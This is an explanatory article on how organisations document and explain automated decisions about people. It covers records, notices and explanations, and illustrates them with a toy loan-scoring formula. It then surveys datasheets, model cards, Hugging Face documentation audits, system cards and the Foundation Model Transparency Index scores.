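# Documentation and Explanation Requirements for AI Decisions

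## Records, notices and explanations in an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that someone makes after seeing the software's result. Lenders use such software to decide on credit, employers on job applications, and public agencies on benefits. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program builds a model from patterns in past cases, and the model turns facts about a new person into a prediction or a score. The organisation that builds the system is the developer, and the one that uses it to make decisions is the deployer. The affected person, such as a loan or job applicant, usually deals with the deployer and has no contract with the developer.

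Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere impose two kinds of duty on organisations that build or use AI systems to make decisions about people. They must document how they built, tested and used the system, and they must tell the affected person something about the decision. The second duty matters partly because people cannot ask about a system they do not know exists. The Joint Committee on Human Rights told the UK Parliament in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often do not know AI is being used in ways that affect them.

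### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores each applicant with one formula:

Score = 300 + 2 × income in thousands − 40 × missed payments − 15 × recent credit applications + 5 × years at address

A score of 350 or more passes. One applicant has an income of 30 thousand, one missed payment, two recent credit applications and two years at the same address:

300 + (2 × 30) − (40 × 1) − (15 × 2) + (5 × 2) = 300 + 60 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 300

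The lender refuses the loan. Anyone who has the formula and the four facts can check the arithmetic. This is rarely possible with a real model, which has far more inputs and often no formula that a person could read. But even in this toy version, the arithmetic doesn't show why a missed payment subtracts 40 points, who chose 350, or whether the applicant really missed a payment.

### From the data to the letter

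Different organisations hold the missing answers, at different points in a chain. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out what an organisation could record at each point. It draws on English administrative law, in which a court reviewing a public body's decision mostly examines how the body reached it, not whether the outcome was right. The records begin before any data exist, when managers decide what the system is for, assess its risks and sign contracts. For the loan, the lender holds these first records, which document its decision to rely on a score. A court would want them if someone challenged the whole scheme.

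Next the developer collects data on past borrowers and labels each one, for example as "repaid" or "defaulted". It can record where the data came from, whom they cover, how it filled the gaps, and what it measured as a stand-in for the outcome it cared about. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of using school grades to stand in for a student's success. Loan labels have the same weakness, because someone has to decide whether a borrower who paid everything back three months late counts as "repaid" or "defaulted". The developer or whoever sold it the data holds these records. A regulator looking for discrimination would want them more than most applicants would.

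Training produces the weights, which are 2, 40, 15 and 5 in the loan formula. At this stage, the developer can record the methods it tried and dropped, the settings, the test results and the measure of success it chose. A deployer should want the test results before it buys. A court's expert might want enough of the other records to rebuild the model, at least roughly.

When the developer sells the system, much of this material stays with the developer. The deployer gets instructions, plus whatever the contract promises. The deployer can record which version it bought and what rights it has to audit the supplier or demand information, and a court deciding who is liable would start with that contract. Often the developer has built its product on another company's general-purpose model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the information from model supplier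 to software developer to human resources department to job applicant, and finds gaps because the later organisations depend on what the earlier ones release. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes the missing information mostly to commercial confidentiality. It adds that some risks arise only when several suppliers' components work together, so no single supplier has a record of them to pass on. Meanwhile, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot or prevent the harm.

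When an application arrives, the system can log the inputs, the score, the time and the model version. The deployer or the company hosting the software usually holds this log. It is the most useful record for the affected person because it would show a wrong entry under "missed payments". However, Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the thresholds and any later processing. Suppliers also update the models they host, so a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without version records, nobody can establish which version produced a disputed result.

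A score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold or reads the number. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat the threshold as an ethical choice. No prediction is perfect, so any threshold will exclude some people who would have repaid and admit some who will not, and the lender decides how much of each error it will tolerate. The threshold of 350 is therefore the lender's policy, and the developer's documents may not mention it. Where a member of staff makes the final decision, the deployer can record what that person saw, whether they departed from the score and why, all of which an appeals body would want to know. Cobbe and colleagues insist that the record cover what staff actually did, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure.

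A municipality's recruitment tool shows how a record can omit information needed to explain a decision. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, mapped the tool before the municipality built it into its hiring. It interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and gives the recruiter a ranked list. Software scores most candidates and outside human assessors score a minority, but the output doesn't show the recruiter which candidates were scored by humans. The two kinds of score mean different things because the assessors take a candidate's earlier answers into account, while the software scores each answer separately. Suppose a rejected candidate appeals, and the official handling the appeal finds strong answers with uniformly low scores. The official can see that something is odd but can't find out why, although the supplier's side of the system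 contains the answer. The older, human procedure was also poorly documented, since managers chose candidates in meetings that left little record except personal notes and rough scores.

Finally, the deployer can keep a copy of the letter, with the date, the reasons it gave and the outcome of any review. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the inputs and the outcome, but less often the step between them: which rule somebody applied, to what material, on whose authority and with what limits. For the loan, a record of that step would give the score, the pass mark, the model version and the person or rule that turned a score of 300 into a refusal. It should date from the day of the refusal, because a later reader can't tell reasons written afterwards from a rationalisation. Brandes also checked 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for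 restricting content or accounts, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. This is a basic omission, though the sample is small and a language model did the coding, with only the author to check it.

Complete records can still be false. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of the respondents, 87% said their organisation recorded information about the system automatically, and 47% said it still kept some records by hand. Almost a quarter had known employees to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because the respondents came from an online panel and were describing their own workplaces.

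### Record, notice, explanation and justification

People often treat these four things as the same, and an organisation can supply one while the affected person is waiting for another.

A record documents a system's data, training, testing and use. An organisation keeps or publishes it whether or not anyone asks about a decision. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records about a system, such as design papers and test results, from records the system produces, such as logs. The two kinds can conflict, since design papers describe what should happen rather than what did.

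A notice is a message telling a person that an automated system is or was in use. It may include reasons but doesn't have to. "We use automated scoring" is a complete notice, even though it tells a refused applicant nothing about the refusal. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) reports that in hiring, only a small percentage of employers post the notices the law requires. Even applicants who know that AI screened them don't know the factors, the scoring method or the threshold.

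An explanation is an account of how a particular decision was made, given to the person it concerns. A justification is a set of reasons why the decision was right under the applicable rules, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out that these reasons need not describe how anyone actually reached it. In the loan example, the sum above is a true explanation of the refusal, but it doesn't settle whether a lender ought to hold recent credit applications against people at all. A lender could also defend a refusal with a respectable reason that played no part in the score.

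Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that affected people want to know why a result is right as well as how it arose, and that most technical methods explain only how it arose. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" more broadly, to mean the case for using a model on a whole population. It is fair to ask a lender for that justification, but it would not settle whether a particular applicant should have got a loan.

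One document can serve as a record, a notice and an explanation. A lender's refusal letter that gives reasons is both a notice and an explanation, and the copy in the lender's files is a record.

### One decision or the whole system

Some explanations cover a system in general, and others cover a single decision. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a loan. The general explanation is that everyone earning above €100,000 gets a loan, and the explanation of the single decision is that the lender rejected this application because of low income. A refused applicant will mostly want the explanation of their own decision, while a regulator worried about safety needs the general one.

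How easy it is to give either account depends on the model. Some models, such as the loan formula or a short list of yes-or-no rules, are readable by design and serve as their own explanation, as long as they are small enough for a person to follow. An opaque model, such as a large neural network, needs a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards. One common method feeds the model slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. This formula describes the model's behaviour near that applicant and may be wrong elsewhere. Fresz and colleagues warn that most current methods do not guarantee a correct account of the model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows that explanations also lose accuracy along a long supply chain, because a company that cannot probe its supplier's model has to base its explanations on the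 supplier's.

Feature attribution gives each input a number that shows how much it moved the result away from a chosen baseline. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit model with a baseline risk of 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The resulting risk is 0.8, which leads to a refusal.

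A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. Fresz and colleagues imagine a lender telling an applicant that five years of employment would have secured the loan. The applicant learns this without seeing the rest of the model.

Recourse is what a person could change about themselves to get a different result next time. Huang and Grote describe a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview, and can now look for an internship.

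Contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it overturned. It starts from the suspicion that the decision was wrong, whereas recourse, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, takes the decision as correct. If the loan applicant never missed a payment, advice about paying on time is useless, and the applicant needs the lender's data instead. Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence should overturn a decision: wrong data, a relevant fact that the model left out, and the existence of equally good models that give different results for the person.

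### Reasons for withholding

Organisations have three main reasons for withholding information, and the first is trade secrecy. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its holder keeps it secret. Publication would end that protection, so a developer has a motive to withhold its weights and training data even from its own customers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), companies that sell AI to US public bodies worried that competitors could work out a system's design from its documentation. Public records laws added to this worry, because anyone who requests a document in a government file may be able to see it. Secrecy can also keep information from the people a decision affects. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how software had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to an outside supplier and was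 protected as intellectual property.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives less weight than vendors do to trade secrecy as a reason for withholding explanations. The ICO's *Benefits and risks* guidance, now under review after a change in the law, takes the view that explaining a decision will not normally expose source code or algorithmic trade secrets. An organisation that leaves out detail, such as the weight of each input, should justify and document the omission.

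The second reason is that an explanation may reveal other people's data. Telling an applicant how the lender treated similar borrowers may reveal something about those borrowers, and a single input can concern two people, as with a joint account. The ICO asks organisations to assess this risk and choose a safe level of detail.

The third is gaming, where people who know the rules may change their inputs without changing what the inputs are supposed to measure. The ICO accepts this as a strong reason in fraud detection but a weak one in most other settings, where knowing the reasons for a decision often helps people make legitimate changes. Gaming and legitimate changes can be hard to tell apart. For example, a loan applicant who learns about the 15 points might put off applying for other credit, which a lender could call either gaming or prudence.

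How far these reasons justify withholding information depends on what is being asked for and who is asking. The four facts about the loan applicant are not the lender's trade secret, and showing them to the applicant reveals nothing about other borrowers. The weights are a harder case, but a court or regulator may be able to examine them in confidence even if the lender would refuse to put them in a letter.

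## Model cards and datasheets

Two proposals from 2018, datasheets and model cards, gave developers formats for documenting their work. A datasheet is a structured set of answers about a dataset, and a model card is a short, structured document about a trained model. For the loan formula, a datasheet would describe the past borrowers whose records the developer used, and a model card would describe the formula and its test results. According to *ES-Trace* (2026), platforms such as Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets, have adopted templates that correspond to the two proposals.

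### Datasheets

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, so an engineer can check whether it suits a circuit before building it in. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) proposed that every dataset come with one too. A model is unlikely to work well in a setting that differs from its training data, and without documentation a user can't easily spot the difference. The comparison with electronics is limited because a manufacturer can measure a resistor, while much of a dataset's datasheet is the creators' own account of their choices.

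The questions fall into seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. Here is a shortened question from each, with what the answer could reveal about the loan data.

| Group | Sample question | For the loan data |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and for what purpose? | Whether someone collected it for lending or for marketing |
| Composition | Does it contain errors or duplicates? | Whether some borrowers appear twice |
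| Collection process | Did the people in it consent? | Whether borrowers agreed to this use of their payment history |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data? | Whether anyone can recheck who counted as a "default" |
| Uses | For which tasks is it unsuitable? | Whether it also suits business loans |
| Distribution | Which licences or other restrictions apply? | Whether the developer may pass it on |
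| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how do users find out? | Whether a corrected payment record reaches the developer |

Gebru and colleagues tested the questions on two existing datasets and with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams answered legal and ethical questions more readily when these were mixed in with the others than when they were in a separate section. After lawyers reviewed the draft, the researchers replaced questions that asked whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about the relevant facts.

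Gebru and colleagues intended datasheets both to inform users and to make dataset creators think. They asked creators to read the composition questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. They did not want anyone to automate the writing, because it is meant to make creators think.

### The BookCorpus datasheet

*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) used BookCorpus to show what a datasheet's questions can uncover even when outsiders answer them years later. BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books that researchers in Toronto and at MIT took from the e-book site Smashwords for a project that matched films to books. Google later used it to train BERT, and OpenAI used it to train early GPT models. Its creators had documented it with a short paragraph and six statistics, including the number of books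 (11,038).

Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different books. Of these, 4,255 appeared once and 2,930 more than once, including six that appeared five times each. The collection had 98 empty files, and 655 files had fewer than the 20,000 words that the creators had given as the minimum, so many books were probably incomplete. Training on this collection would unintentionally expose a model to some novels several times as often as others.

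Many books also carried copyright terms. A sentence saying that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appeared 111 times, and a similar one appeared 109 times. The writers had offered their books free to readers and had not agreed to this use. Bandy and Vincent concluded that distributing the collection violated the restrictions on many books, but left the details to copyright experts.

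BookCorpus was also skewed toward romance, which made up 26.1% of its books, compared with 16.0% of those listed on Smashwords in 2021. The comparison is rough because the BookCorpus figure includes duplicates and Smashwords had grown by 2021. Some of the romances are explicit and meant for adults, and a language model trained on them could produce similar text for people who didn't ask for it.

Bandy and Vincent couldn't establish which of the dataset's creators had collected the books, exactly when, or whether anyone had kept the raw files. The creators could easily have recorded this at the time. Bandy and Vincent could inspect the original files only because a security flaw let them download the collection, which the creators no longer offered to the public.

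### The nine parts of a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document of one or two pages for trained models. They illustrated its nine parts with a model that detects smiles in photographs:

1. Model details: who built the model, when, and which version and type it is. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built the smile detector in 2018.
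2. Intended use, including uses to avoid. The detector is for tasks such as finding smiling photos automatically. It is unsuitable for judging emotions.
3. Factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that might affect performance. The researchers tested gender and age. They also listed skin type, camera and lighting as relevant, but lacked the data to test them.
4. Metrics: which error rates the developer reports, at what threshold, and why.
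5. Evaluation data: what the developer tested the model on, in this case a public set of celebrity photographs.
6. Training data: for the smile detector, other photographs from the same set.
7. Quantitative analyses: the test results, broken down by group.
8. Ethical considerations, such as sensitive data and possible harms.
9. Caveats and recommendations. The main caveat here was that the test did not cover race or skin type.

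Developers can leave a good deal out of a model card. When training data is proprietary, Mitchell and colleagues asked only for basic facts, such as the mix of groups in the data. One of their example cards covers Toxicity, a model that scores how offensive an online comment is. Its training data is proprietary, and the card describes the sources only in general terms.

### Testing by subgroup

An average can hide a group for which a model works badly. At the threshold in its card, the smile detector's four overall error rates were all between 4% and 14%. But one of them, the false discovery rate (the share of detected smiles that aren't really smiles), was much higher for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole also had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed a larger share of their smiles.

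Testing a model on one characteristic at a time, such as race or sex, may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so Black women had no chance of either job.

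The same thing can happen with a loan model. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 1,000 past borrowers who all repaid and counts how many it would have refused.

| Group | Borrowers who repaid | Wrongly refused | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men under 60 | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Men 60 and over | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Women under 60 | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Women 60 and over | 50 | 12 | 24% |
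| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The overall error rate is 5%. It is 4% for men and about 6% for women, and 4% and about 7% for the two age groups. Only splitting by sex and age together shows that the model would turn away almost a quarter of the older women who repaid. That group has just 50 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14% to 37%. This uncertainty is why Mitchell and colleagues want cards to include confidence intervals where possible. Each further split leaves fewer people in every group and makes the results less certain. The developer also needs to know each borrower's age and sex, and Gebru and colleagues point out that this information may be unavailable because of privacy and data protection.

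Results also go out of date when a model is updated. Early users of Toxicity noticed that it handled comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly. Mitchell and colleagues tested it separately for each such term and found the weakness in version 1, but much more consistent results across terms in version 5. Their test sentences came from templates in which only the identity term changed, so they covered a narrow range of comments. Even so, anyone who relied on the card for version 1 would have misjudged version 5.

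### What developers write in practice

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used software to search the cards for keywords that indicate each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
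|---|---:|---:|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. A keyword search doesn't measure the quality of a section, so the useful share may be even lower. Developers who reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that was central to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal.

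Dataset cards, Hugging Face's version of datasheets, were often missing or empty. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that only 30.9% of 24,065 datasets had a non-empty card in March 2023. Among datasets with a card, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

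Popular models may have better cards because good cards attract users, or because well-known developers have more time to write them. Liang and colleagues tested whether adding detailed cards increases downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They made the same comparison for 92 similar models without new cards. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, compared with 2.4% for the comparison group. For the 16 models in the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (confidence interval 11% to 47%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

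Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. But the holiday also fell within three weeks of the second upload, so it doesn't explain the difference very well. The experiment doesn't establish whether better cards attract users, and extra downloads wouldn't show that anyone had chosen a more suitable model.

More recent audits find the same gaps, although nearly every popular model now has a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had safety-specific information. Much of this information was general warnings that a model might produce harmful content, with no description of the tests or the failures the developer had seen.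 Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered such topics, and who had developed the model mattered more. This is consistent with the earlier audits because they compared the most popular models with all the rest, while Chae and colleagues looked only within the top 500.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Only about 60% covered uses to avoid, and about 20% covered how to interpret the model's results. The figure for evaluation is far higher than the one Liang and colleagues reported, which shows how much these percentages depend on the sample and on what counts as covering a topic. The overall pattern is more consistent, since *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) also found that cards covered technical matters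 well but governance matters, such as how to report an incident, poorly.

In the largest of the new audits, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to turn the public information about 97,940 models into standardised lists of components. The lists gave training or other datasets for 39% of models, technical limitations for 17%, a safety assessment for 10% and an intended use for none. The zero is hard to believe, because *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The card for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, has a section on intended use. The software probably missed such sections, and it may have missed some limitations as well.

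*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them. Nearly two-thirds of the publishers who answered said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while 13% said the same of competitive concerns. However, these publishers had already chosen to release their models. A company that sells hiring or credit software has more to lose from disclosure and is less likely to put its models on Hugging Face, so the survey and the audits provide little evidence about such companies.

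### Who writes the card, and who checks it

Documenting a model honestly may put its developer at a disadvantage. If one company's card shows a 24% error rate for older women and a rival's card gives only an overall 5%, the rival looks better, even if its model is worse. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would compare cards and so give developers a reason to provide detail, but there is little evidence of this. The download experiment gave mixed results, and Chae and colleagues concluded from their audit that demand does not drive this kind of documentation. They want minimum disclosure requirements for all developers. A legal duty, such as the EU's rule that high-risk systems must have a technical file, at least requires developers to write something.

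A model card's accuracy relies on the "integrity of the creator(s)", as Mitchell and colleagues wrote. They doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results, and they also recommended outside audits. Hugging Face cards go through nothing like the peer review of a scientific paper, as Liang and colleagues note. When Ajibode and colleagues asked users to pick their three main worries about reusing a model, 42% chose performance that did not match the developer's claims, making it the most common choice. The survey did not measure how often such claims are false. The longer system cards that developers publish with large models also rely on the developer's integrity when nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

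Even an accurate card describes only the model, but a decision also depends on how the deployer uses it. Suppose the loan developer correctly reports a 5% error rate at a pass mark of 350. A lender that raises the pass mark to 400 will refuse more people who would have repaid, and the 5% figure no longer applies. It may not apply at 350 either if the lender's customers differ from the people in the test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing on difficult cases as well as typical ones. This helps, but a developer can't foresee every deployer's customers, so the deployer has to run its own tests and keep records of them.

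Chae and colleagues found that developers who build on an earlier model, for example by training a new one on its outputs, rarely disclose this in any standard way. Later users therefore can't tell which faults the new model may have inherited.

### Attempts to improve the cards

As one remedy, Chae and colleagues propose a better template, a safety card on which developers would list the earlier models that shaped theirs, the source of its safety training, and the tests they ran. Because a card alone can't stop anyone from misusing a model, they would pair it with a usage policy and a licence that makes the policy binding. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, a mandatory model card was among the three measures users most wanted, while the publishers' top three were about naming, version numbers and a chart of how models descend from one another.

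A compulsory template would guarantee that the headings exist, but not that developers write anything useful under them. In the lists that Erfan and colleagues compiled, nearly every model had an entry under "description", but only 211 of the 97,940 entries went beyond a placeholder. The software may have inserted many of those placeholders itself, in which case a form can look complete even when the developer has written nothing.

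Generating model cards automatically could save time. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used a language model to write cards for 48 models from their papers and technical files, then compared the results with the existing human-written cards. They found that 54% of the generated cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The generated cards matched the human-written ones least well in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. The sample consisted of popular models with long English cards, and the quality of the output depended heavily on whether a paper was available. Neglected models without papers provide less source material for this method, although they have a greater need for cards.

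A language model can't supply the results of a subgroup test that nobody ran, but it can gather what a developer has already written in scattered places. In a second experiment, Toma and colleagues used one to rearrange existing cards into the standard template, and a median of 4.5% of the information was lost. This is useful clerical work, and a person can check it against the original. But automatic writing also removes the step that Gebru and colleagues cared about, in which creators have to think through the answers. Liang and colleagues found that most of the environmental sections came from automated tools, with wording that matched the tools' templates exactly. They welcomed this. Automation makes sense for energy use because software can measure emissions during training without anyone's judgement, but a person has to decide who might suffer from a model's errors.

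Other researchers have tried to make cards easier for non-experts. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that digital cards include a slider for the threshold, so that readers could watch the error rates change as they moved it. A loan officer could then see how error rates for older women change when the pass mark rises from 350 to 400, without knowing any statistics. According to Erfan and colleagues, Crisan and colleagues later examined how interactivity in cards affects understanding and trust.

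Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to pursue remedies. A refused applicant who found the 24% figure would have grounds to ask the lender to review her application. She still wouldn't know whether the model had misjudged her, because that depends on her own data and score, which a model card doesn't contain.

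## What developers of large models disclose about training

Companies that build hiring or lending software on a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, depend on what the model's developer discloses about its training. Developers of the largest models publish long reports on how they tested a model but very little about its training data.

### Writing a datasheet for the web

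The developer in the loan example could answer most of a datasheet's questions by inspecting the table of past borrowers it trained on or asking whoever compiled it. A developer that trains on much of the web can't do this. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 200,000 years to read them.

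Software can count duplicates, identify languages and flag some personal information, but it can't establish whether the people who wrote millions of web pages agreed to their use in training, or whether what they wrote is true. Even the datasheet's opening question, about who created the data and why, has a different answer for every site.

The web is also only one of several sources of training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists existing public datasets, crawled web pages, data from the developer's own users, licensed data, new material from paid workers, and synthetic data, which is usually the output of another model. A full datasheet for synthetic data would have to cover the training of that other model too, and its developer may have published nothing.

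Developers can still answer many of the questions easily. They know which publishers they paid, what their web crawlers are called and which filters they applied. The data is too large for anyone to describe every document, but its size doesn't explain why a developer would leave out its main suppliers. Wan and colleagues allow for the size by asking only for the five largest sources of each kind. Of the 13 companies they scored, only IBM named its licensed sources, although journalists have reported widely on licensing deals.

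### From dataset tables to system cards

OpenAI disclosed more about how it trained GPT-3 than about how it trained GPT-4. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, included a table of five training datasets with the size of each and its share of the training mix. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the mix. The table gave less detail than a datasheet would, identifying two of the datasets only as "Books1" and "Books2" without listing the titles they contained. The 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of how OpenAI built the dataset, how large the model was or how much computing power the training took. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

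OpenAI published the GPT-4 report with a system card, a long account of the model's risks, the tests the company had run and the safeguards it had added. More than 50 outside experts helped look for dangerous behaviour. Other developers adopted the format, and the cards grew longer. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from May 2025, ran to about 120 pages but had only about a paragraph on the sources of the training data. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, was similarly brief on this point. These two cards show how little information about training data a system card can contain, though both companies have since released newer models.

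| | Claude 4 card | GPT-5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Public information on the internet up to March 2025 | Public information on the internet |
| Other organisations | Non-public data from third parties | Information from partners |
| Paid workers | Data from labelling services and contractors | Information from human trainers and researchers |
| Users | Data from users who had opted in | Information that users provide |
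| Cleaning | Removal of duplicates, and classification | Filters for quality, personal information and harmful content |

Anthropic was more specific about the end date and the users' consent. Otherwise the passages are nearly the same, since both list kinds of sources without naming any. A company that wants to build hiring software on either model can't tell from them whether the data included, say, CVs or discussions of job applicants.

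Wan and colleagues suggest commercial reasons for this imbalance. Good test results help sell a model. A list of sources could help copyright holders sue, and Anthropic settled a copyright suit by authors for $1.5 billion. Companies may also regard their spending on computing as a competitive advantage and deliberately withhold it.

Secrecy about the data also makes the long sections on tests less informative, because the training data may have included the test questions. The GPT-3 paper estimated how much this affected its results. In 2025, none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. Twelve published results on their model's abilities, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

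### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The figures about the 13 companies come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. "Foundation model" is their term for a general-purpose model on which others can build. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point:

- 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, paid labour, computing power and energy.
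- 30 cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and release.
- 36 cover its use, including who uses it, the rules for users and how the company handles incidents.

The researchers contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two members of the team then scored each indicator separately and settled their disagreements, which arose in about a tenth of cases. Each company could respond to its draft score, and these exchanges raised the average score by almost ten points.

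| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues repeated the exercise about six months later, but this time they asked companies for reports and counted anything the companies agreed to publish in them. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so the higher scores did reflect more disclosure, though companies published much of it only because the researchers asked.

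The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because several things changed at once, including the list of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the list, with scores of 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) kept only nine of its earlier indicators unchanged and made many of the others stricter. A company could previously earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% the year before to 30%. Without these reports, researchers have to rely on public sources, and they miss information. For the six companies without reports, an AI agent found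 information on an average of 13 indicators per company that the human team had overlooked.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's fell by 37 points. Changes in method probably don't fully explain these drops, because Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same new indicators and lost six points or fewer. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, improved substantially.

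The scores by topic follow the same pattern as the system cards. This selection shows the share of available points that each company earned.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Properties of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Usage data | 60% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| Computing power | 0% | 11% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| How the company acquired data | 25% | 33% | 8% | 100% | 31% |
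| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 37% |
| Rules for users | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

Companies scored lowest on properties of the data, a topic that covers the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders can inspect it, and whether they could recreate it from the description. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights, but each received only the point for size.

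The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues think such customers have more use for information about training, because a company that builds on a model takes on some of its risks. This offers some support for Mitchell and colleagues' hope that buyers would reward good documentation. But Amazon is in the same category and scored 39, and four companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

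### What a high score means

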